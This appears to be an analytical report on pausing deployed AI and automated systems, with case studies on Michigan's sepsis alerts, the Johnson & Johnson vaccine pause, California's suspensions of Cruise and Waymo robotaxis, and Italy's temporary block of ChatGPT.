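The number of alerts barely changed at first because the hospitals were emptying while the share of patients with an alert was rising. Anyone tracking alerts per patient would have seen the change about a week before it showed in the raw count. If Michigan followed the average pattern, its committee acted within a week or two of the count starting to rise.

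A rise in alerts doesn't show that the model was wrong, and Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and an accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them. But the drop in patients can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 would be 14%, not 21%. The other alerts came from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model misjudged, and we can't tell from these counts how many came from each group.

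### Dataset shift

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alerts to *dataset shift*, in which a machine-learning system performs badly because the data it processes in use differ from the data its developers built it on. At Michigan, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis because a fever now often meant COVID-19, but the model's formula stayed the same.

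Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A hospital may adopt a new system of diagnostic codes, or a city hospital may take over rural clinics with different patients. If insurers pay more for sepsis than for other conditions, doctors record more sepsis. Under the paper's checklist, the committee monitors accuracy and asks the IT department for notice of every change upstream of a model, while doctors and nurses report when its predictions stop matching their own judgement.

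Most shifts are much harder to notice than a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that researchers trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Nurses would probably not notice such a small, slow change.

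Dataset shift is a plausible explanation for the increase in alerts at Michigan, but nobody has confirmed it by measuring the alerts' accuracy in those weeks. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues say only that shift could have caused the increase. Singh co-wrote both papers, so the published account comes largely from people close to the decision.

COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis caused by COVID-19 in 28.2% of COVID-positive stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. In the first three months, a third of the patients with this sepsis died. Some of the alerts were therefore probably right. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could start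 a routine meant for a different illness.

### What the alerts were worth

The published accounts of the pause include no patient outcomes, so its effect on deaths is unknown. The best indirect evidence is how useful the alerts were.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.87 counting every score up to discharge, but many of those scores came after the patient had sepsis. It was 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 using only scores from before doctors had ordered any relevant test or treatment.

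The model mostly flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Among patients whose scores reached 6 before any such order, about 5% had sepsis, nearly the same as the 4.9% rate among all patients in the study. Part of the drop may be because the model has little data that early in a stay, but that is when an alert is most useful.

The model also performed badly before the pandemic. In June 2021, Michigan researchers published a study of patients from December 2018 to October 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) gives one likely reason. Epic trained the model on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician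 intervened, so it learned to predict which patients the hospital would bill for sepsis. Epic replied that the study left out the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. Later results from other hospitals were no better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83.

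The committee therefore had a stronger case for stopping the alerts than the one it acted on, because the alert had already been weak for at least a year when the pandemic made it intolerable.

Other evidence suggests that sepsis alerts can save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. If Michigan's alerts had brought even part of that benefit, switching them off would have led to more deaths. However, the studies covered alert systems in general, and only in emergency departments. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, Epic's warning came with a team-based routine for acting on it. Epic's nursing director said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that this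 worked well enough to end the trial early. Even a warning that predicts poorly can help if it makes a team check patients promptly. Kamran and colleagues' results still suggest that Michigan lost little by switching its alerts off, and the smaller the loss from stopping a system, the less likely a fault has to be to justify stopping it.

The hospital appears to have turned off only the alerts, although Finlayson and colleagues use the word "deactivated". Kamran and colleagues had scores for all adult stays up to December 2020, so the model apparently kept running in the background. This was a restriction rather than a full suspension, and it preserved the data that researchers later needed to evaluate the model.

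The alerts eventually came back. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) state in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan and three other health systems all used the original model for live alerts until they replaced it with version 2. Their Michigan data on version 2 start in November 2024. None of these accounts gives the date the original alerts returned or the conditions for restoring them.

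### The second version, and monitoring today

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients, which addresses part of the problem of moving a model from one population to another. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% of the patients it flagged at Michigan developed sepsis, and the highest figure among the four was 26%. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

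So version 2 is clearly better, but it still produces many false alarms, and no one has yet established whether it reduces deaths. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using version 2 and more than 100 still using the original.

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* now requires a new model to run in the background for six months before the committee decides whether staff should see its output. Endorsement requires a unanimous vote, with at least six of nine departments present. The charter has no procedure for switching off a tool in an emergency. The committee meets monthly, though its chairs can call extra meetings.

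ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that, in the same survey, 82% checked accuracy and 79% monitored models after introducing them. These figures somewhat overstate how much hospitals check, because fewer did so for all or most of their models. Manufacturers seem to do less. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) come with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

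One workable method is to monitor a model's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, did this for a model that identifies patients at risk of hospitalisation. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a change in the results of one blood test, caused by a new testing kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. Checks like this can find a problem before anyone knows which patients fell ill, although this warning still came months after the change. They also can't show whether the model's predictions got worse.

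Measuring the predictions directly is also difficult, because treatment can prevent the outcome the model predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls this problem confounding medical interventions. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time to prevent sepsis, the patient's record shows an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. The model therefore appears worse when staff respond well. Running the model silently avoids this problem, because nobody acts on its scores.

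### Six cases and a ten-day pause

Vaccine regulators have much more practice at acting on early reports. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, recommended that the United States pause use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine (CDC and FDA, 2021). Clinics had given more than 6.8 million doses, and six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain, together with a low platelet count, 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

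The cases came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a national database that collects reports of health problems after vaccination. A report to VAERS does not establish that the vaccine caused the problem. The agencies acted before they knew whether the vaccine had caused the clots, partly because a pause could immediately reduce the risk of harmful treatment. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, a blood thinner that may harm patients with this condition. The announcement warned doctors about heparin and told recently vaccinated people which symptoms to watch for.

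Six cases in 6.8 million doses is 0.9 per million, but with so few cases the estimate is very rough. The standard 95% range for a count of six is about 2 to 13, or 0.3 to 1.9 cases per million doses. By the end of the review, FDA had confirmed 15 cases, including the original six, more than the top of that range. The range doesn't account for late reports. Some people vaccinated in early April had not yet fallen ill on the 13th, and the announcement itself probably prompted doctors to recognise and report more cases.

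CDC's outside advisory committee on vaccines met the day after the pause began and again on 23 April. At the second meeting it heard from the manufacturer and a safety subgroup, and considered an analysis of risks and benefits. The agencies lifted the pause that evening, having concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for everyone aged 18 and over (CDC, 2021). The main change was to add a warning about the clots to the fact sheets for patients and providers.

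All 15 patients were women under 60. If women had received half the doses and faced the same risk as men, the chance that all 15 patients would be women was about 1 in 33,000. The agencies could have restricted the vaccine to men and older women, but they kept it available to all adults and relied on the warning. In May 2022, after further cases, the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not get or would not accept another one.

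The pause itself can't have prevented many clots. There were roughly two cases per million doses, so delaying a million doses would prevent about two cases, and only if those people then took a different vaccine. The warning about heparin may have mattered more, since it also helped people who had already been vaccinated.

The main fear about the pause was that it would discourage vaccination. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large online surveys of US adults. About 66% of respondents had heard of the pause, and 44% of those named blood clots as the reason without prompting. Among unvaccinated people, the share who were hesitant was rising before the pause, kept rising during it and levelled off afterwards. The paper concludes that the pause is unlikely to have been a major barrier to vaccination.

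This is reassuring, but it does not isolate the effect of the pause. The recommendation covered the whole country, so the surveys had no comparison group that kept using the vaccine. The surveys also found that people who said the pause had made them less willing to be vaccinated were less inclined to take any COVID-19 vaccine, and the effect depended on how much respondents trusted the health authorities. Informing patients about the clotting risk was the main condition for resuming, but 22% of the 30 respondents who received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause said nobody had told them about it, though this sample is very small.

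### How far the vaccine comparison goes

Six reports were enough for a national decision because the illness was so rare and distinctive, and because the agencies knew roughly how many doses clinics had given, so they could estimate a rate. Michigan could likewise divide its alerts by its patients. An AI developer can often calculate a similar rate because it can count queries and users, but a regulator usually can't unless the developer shares its usage figures.

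The public review used for the vaccine would also work well for AI. Within ten days, every US doctor could learn what the agencies had found and why they were resuming vaccination. Michigan's decision to pause its sepsis alerts protected only its own staff and patients. Wong and colleagues published their figures from the 24 hospitals in November 2021, 19 months after the pause and long after the first wave of COVID-19. With a shared reporting system, other hospitals might have learned in spring 2020 that their sepsis alerts were rising too.

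The agencies could add the vaccine reports together because the vaccine given in April was the same product as the one given in March. The original sepsis model also had a fixed formula, and only the patients changed. Reports about a chatbot are harder to combine, because a developer may update it several times while they are coming in, and some will then describe a version that no longer exists. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that medical device rules also traditionally assume a fixed product, which makes approval before use insufficient for models that keep learning.

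The agencies also knew what counted as a case, because doctors can confirm a clot with a scan and a low platelet count with a blood test. Sepsis is harder to define. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases depending on which of three established definitions they used, and the AUROC varied from 0.85 to 0.94. People counting cases of "harmful advice" from a chatbot would probably disagree even more about what to include.

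Vaccines and chatbots also differ in their substitutes. Americans who could not get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had two others to choose from, and VAERS covered both. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can switch to any of dozens of others within minutes, including models with weaker safeguards that run on a home computer, where no one collects incident reports.

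## Driverless taxis in California: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

When driverless taxis are suspended, passengers can usually take taxis with human drivers instead, and there are good statistics on how often human drivers crash. Driverless taxis are therefore one of the few AI systems whose risk can be compared numerically with that of the substitute. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again. In November 2026, the DMV barred the driverless cars of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, from freeways but left them on city streets.

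The DMV decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Their jurisdictions overlap (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023), and in the summer of 2023 the two agencies took opposing approaches.

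### What the regulators could see in 2023

The most systematic data came from crash reports. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that required companies to report a serious crash involving automated driving within a day of learning about it and to send an update ten days later. Companies testing in California also had to report each collision to the DMV within ten days and file a yearly count of how often a human had taken over from the software.

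None of these reports covered a car that blocked a fire engine without touching it. The city's emergency services recorded such cases themselves, and by August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had logged more than 50 that year. Most were near misses, and the people who recorded them had no stake in the companies. The records were hard to turn into a rate, because firefighters wrote down when a car got in their way but didn't know how many miles the cars had driven.

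San Francisco had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand. On 10 August the commission approved 24-hour paid service throughout the city anyway. A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that had its siren and red lights on. The DMV then asked Cruise to cut its fleet by half, as InsideEVs reported, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

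This restriction limited how much the cars drove. Halving the miles roughly halves the expected number of crashes, whatever causes them, so it is a reasonable first step for a regulator that doesn't know what is wrong. But it did not make the remaining cars any less likely to make mistakes.

### The collision and the video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). She survived with serious injuries.

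Cruise met the DMV and other agencies the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise played at their meeting ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video at the meeting.

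The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the department received the full video. The suspension took effect immediately and had no set end, but Cruise could still test with a human safety driver. The DMV said it had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and would not approve an application until the company had met the requirements to the department's satisfaction (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

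California's order applied only within the state, but two days later Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless service nationwide, saying it needed to rebuild public trust.

### Unsafe cars and withheld information

The DMV's statement cites four provisions of state regulations. Three are about safety, and cover vehicles that are not safe for the public, company conduct that makes testing an unreasonable risk, and danger that requires immediate suspension. The fourth, from the rules on deployment, applies when the manufacturer has "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. The DMV relied only on the safety provisions to suspend the driverless testing permit, so it could have stopped driverless testing even if Cruise had been completely open.

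It is harder to say whether it would have. On 3 October the DMV knew that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown into its path. Many human drivers would have hit her too, and the DMV let the service continue. By 24 October it also knew that the car had driven on with a person underneath it, and that it had not heard this from Cruise. The DMV learned both facts at about the same time, so the timing does not show which mattered more. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported both as reasons for the suspension.

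Withholding information also affects the safety case, because a regulator estimates the probability of a fault largely from what the company tells it. If the company leaves the worst part out of one report, the regulator has to trust all its other reports less, including the reassuring ones. The regulator also no longer knows which functions work, which makes it harder to choose a narrow restriction. Under the decision rule set out earlier, both effects favour suspending the whole service.

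The two grounds also call for different conditions for lifting a suspension. New software can fix a car that misjudges a collision, but it isn't evidence that the company will report the next one properly.

### The recall, the inquiry and the end of Cruise

Cruise fixed the software quickly, recalling all 950 of its driverless cars in early November 2023. In US vehicle law, a *recall* is a formal programme to remedy a safety defect, and a software update is enough, so the word doesn't imply that anyone retrieved or disabled the cars. Cruise's update changed how a car behaves after a crash, so that it would stay where it was in a case like this one.

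Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 39% at one per 10 million miles but only 5% at one per 100 million, so the lower rate looks doubtful. Even at the higher rate, Cruise would expect only one more such collision in twice the distance its cars had already driven, so the dragging fault alone was not a strong reason to keep every car off the road for months. The case for a long suspension depended on what other faults the cars might have and whether Cruise would disclose them.

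General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. Its report, released in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. According to the lawyers, staff had meant to rely on the full video to show officials what happened, but a poor internet connection interfered in several meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. An engineering firm, Exponent, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have stayed still.

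The client paid for this investigation, so its finding on intent warrants caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging, and the CPUC $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, whereas General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016. Losing its permits was a far larger punishment for Cruise than any of the fines.

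Cruise went back to testing with human drivers in several cities in 2024 but did not resume driverless service. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension probably contributed to that decision, since it kept Cruise from offering driverless rides for more than a year while Waymo kept expanding. General Motors might have stopped the funding anyway, because Cruise was already losing billions of dollars before the collision.

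### Reporting rules in 2026

The Standing General Order was still in use in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment had given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the compulsory report five days later, according to the notice opening the agency's investigation (NHTSA, 2026). Officials heard early because Waymo chose to tell them. A company that behaved as Cruise did could now wait five days before filing anything.

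California tightened its rules in spring 2026. The DMV had consulted on the new regulations from April 2025 and revised the text twice, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The regulations require companies to report more data and give the department more enforcement tools, Sierra Daily News reported. They also address one of the fire department's main complaints from 2023 by letting emergency officials declare a temporary no-go zone and order a company to move its cars out of it. The company has two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. If its cars break the order, it risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

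The federal order still has a large gap because it covers only crashes. If a robotaxi drives past a line of cones at speed and hits nobody, the company does not have to report the near miss. Such events do appear in recall reports, where a manufacturer has to explain how it found the defect, but by then the company has already decided what to do. Much of what the public knows about Waymo's trouble on freeways comes from these reports.

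### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began driverless passenger trips on freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. The first serious problems became known in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, describes 13 times its vehicles entered freeway construction zones in a little over five weeks. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists 11 more entries, which the November recall covers.

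| Dates in 2026 | Entries into construction zones or closed lanes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, all in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7, all in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, then recalls 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | None announced until the DMV acted |
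| 9 November | 3 | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California freeways on 11 November |

In Phoenix the cars had failed to recognise signs closing the ramps. In the Bay Area they had driven between the cones, either because they did not recognise the construction zone or because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who said their car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. The public heard about that ride because the passenger posted about it online. The recall report later showed that seven cars had done something similar on the same day.

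Waymo's internal safety committee met the day after the May cluster and took the cars off freeways without waiting to find the cause. The company then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the cars when uncertain. It began installing the update on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Freeway rides resumed for Bay Area passengers at about the end of July.

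The update did not solve the problem. Waymo counted 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. Without the freeway mileage for each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate per mile fell. If Waymo drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the update may have helped a good deal.

The DMV based its decision on two events. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson told KQED that the events followed restrictions and corrective measures for the same problem in May. The recurrence was important evidence because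 it showed that Waymo's earlier assurance about the cause had been wrong or incomplete.

The order came six days after the Burlingame entries. In May Waymo had restricted its own operations within about a day, but this time its cars were still using freeways on 9 November, when three more of them entered closed lanes. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Freeway service had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

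The order is much narrower than the one against Cruise. It changes both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and testing, but only for freeways. City service continued, with more than half a million rides a week according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo also kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect the data it needs for a fix. The DMV could limit the order to freeways because it knew where the fault appeared, and it has not accused Waymo of hiding anything.

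The ban will last until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", the spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. There is no timetable for lifting the ban. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over how they handle closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy at the end of the month, so it was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. It filed a second recall the same day because cars misread police hand signals at intersections, and had already finished the update for that problem on 6 November.

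Doubts about Waymo's earlier fixes are a reason to ask for more than a software update this time. In September 2025 Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that had slowed for a stopped school bus and then driven on before the bus withdrew its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo recalled the software and updated it. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened afterward, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Koopman, a safety engineer, had made the same criticism months earlier in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, which counted the first construction-zone recall as the third time a quick fix by Waymo had failed.

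Waymo could test whether a fix worked by driving three times the average freeway distance its cars used to travel between entries into closed lanes. If no car entered a closed lane over that distance, Waymo could be about 95% confident that the new rate of entries is lower than the old one. A specialist could be at the wheel for most of those miles, provided that Waymo counts each time the specialist has to prevent an entry. The DMV has not published a numerical condition of this kind.

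### Does stopping a safer driver cost lives?

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In September 2026 it announced that over 271 million miles its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for the human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. If human drivers took over all of Waymo's miles, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles. On this argument, a regulator that suspends Waymo to protect the public would cause more injuries than it prevents.

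The size of the safety advantage is the first thing to check, because Waymo did the study and chose the human benchmark. That choice affects the result, since human crash rates vary with the city and the type of road, and many minor crashes are never reported to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to interpret than data on human drivers. Still, the IIHS has no stake in Waymo and reached the same conclusion, so Waymo's cars very likely crash less often than human drivers on average.

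The average combines very different results from individual cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the IIHS reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

The argument also assumes that a human-driven car replaces every cancelled Waymo trip. Some passengers would take a train, walk or stay at home. Suppose these alternatives cause no injuries. If human drivers crash at rate *h* and Waymo at rate *w*, and human-driven cars replace a share *s* of Waymo's miles, the suspension increases crashes only when *s* × *h* is greater than *w*. The break-even share is *w*/*h*, which is 100% minus Waymo's percentage reduction in the crash rate compared with human drivers.

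| Comparison | Waymo's reduction | Share of miles that human drivers must replace before a suspension adds crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes | 82% | 18% |
| IIHS, all cities | 68% | 32% |
| IIHS, Phoenix | 76% | 24% |
| IIHS, Los Angeles | 71% | 29% |
| IIHS, San Francisco | 35% | 65% |

A complete suspension in Phoenix would probably lead to more crashes, because most people there travel by car and human drivers would almost certainly replace more than a quarter of the driverless miles. The effect in San Francisco is much less clear, because the city has good public transport and short distances. There seem to be no published data on how passengers travelled when Waymo or Cruise stopped, so the share of miles that human drivers would replace, which is the most important number in the argument, is a guess.

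The result could also change depending on how many miles people drive in place of the robotaxis, and who drives them. Waymo's total includes the miles its cars drive empty on the way to their next passengers. A ride-hailing driver would also drive such miles, but a passenger who drives a private car instead would not. The benchmark represents human drivers in general, including drunk and very tired ones. A sober professional is probably safer than that average, so a suspension would do less harm if professionals replaced the robotaxis, but someone who drives home drunk from a bar because no robotaxi is available is far more dangerous than average.

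The injury data don't show that a suspension leads to more deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on US roads, so human drivers at the national average would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. That is too few to measure Waymo's effect on deaths directly. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, so we can infer that its cars probably prevent deaths as well.

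The argument is weakest against the measure California took, a freeway ban that left in place the city service, where Waymo has most of its record. Some passengers can still make the same trip by Waymo on city streets, though more slowly. For those who switch to a human driver on the freeway, the added risk is probably well below three injury crashes per million miles, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

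An average crash rate is also a poor measure of the risk from a rare fault that could kill several people at once. Road workers on a closed lane do not expect traffic at freeway speed. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, but 11 entries are too few to rule out a high risk. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 entries. Even if the chance were 5% per entry, there would be a collision about every ten weeks if entries continued at the autumn rate.

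Whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes depends on that probability and on how many freeway miles human drivers have taken over. Waymo could estimate both well, the first from its simulations of what would have happened in each entry and the second from its booking records. If it published these estimates, the DMV would have a better basis than the citywide crash comparison for deciding when to lift the ban.

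In 2023 Cruise had also published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. Those figures were not enough to decide whether to suspend Cruise, partly because regulators had stopped trusting what the company told them. Passengers also had a different alternative than in the Waymo case in 2026, because many of Cruise's passengers in San Francisco could switch to Waymo. Suspending Cruise there therefore did not necessarily put them back in cars with human drivers.

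## Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT in 2023

When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, it had no count of harms, whereas California's regulators could judge driverless taxis partly by their crashes. The Garante had news reports, including some about a data leak ten days earlier, and the results of its own check of the service. Its urgent order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. Economists have since used those weeks to estimate what people lose when a popular AI system suddenly becomes unavailable.

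### The leak and the order

On 20 March a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. In its account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the fault to a piece of open-source software and apologised. It fixed the bug the same day and later told the Garante that it had notified 440 people in Italy.

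The text of the order, Garante Privacy (2023), does not mention the leak, although the authority's later decision describes it as the origin of the case. The order relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and gives four other grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or the people whose data it had collected, how it used that data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training on personal data. The GDPR requires one from a fixed list, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh.
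- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
- Nothing checked users' ages. OpenAI's terms set a minimum of 13, so younger children could get unsuitable answers.

Anyone could check most of this by reading OpenAI's website and opening an account, so the authority could be fairly sure that the faults existed, unlike the vaccine regulators after six cases. The authority knew much less about how much harm the faults did.

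Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante used it to order OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy while the authority investigated. Disobeying the order could bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales, and Italian law adds a prison sentence of three months to two years.

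The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for the four-member board to meet. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days, and the board ratified this one on 8 April. OpenAI had no hearing beforehand. It had 20 days to reply and, as a company based abroad, 60 days to appeal to a court.

A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. People in Italy lost the whole service, but it kept running elsewhere. The block did little for Italians who had never used ChatGPT, because their data remained in the trained models and people abroad could still ask about them.

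### The conditions for return

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the authority's board by video two days later. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The block would lift as soon as OpenAI met the first seven, without another decision by the board. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned that day, 29 days after the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which closed the case, includes the company's answers to each condition.

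| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages about training |
| Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Gave users in Europe a form for objections and deletion requests |
| Correct false personal data or, if that is impossible, delete it | 30 April | Took requests through the form or by email, and was still researching correction |
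| Show the privacy notice before registration | 30 April | Linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop using a contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on legitimate interest |
| Let users object to training on their chats | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Screen out minors by the age they state | 30 April | Refused anyone who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed |
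| Plan and introduce real age verification | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Listed options in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing them first |

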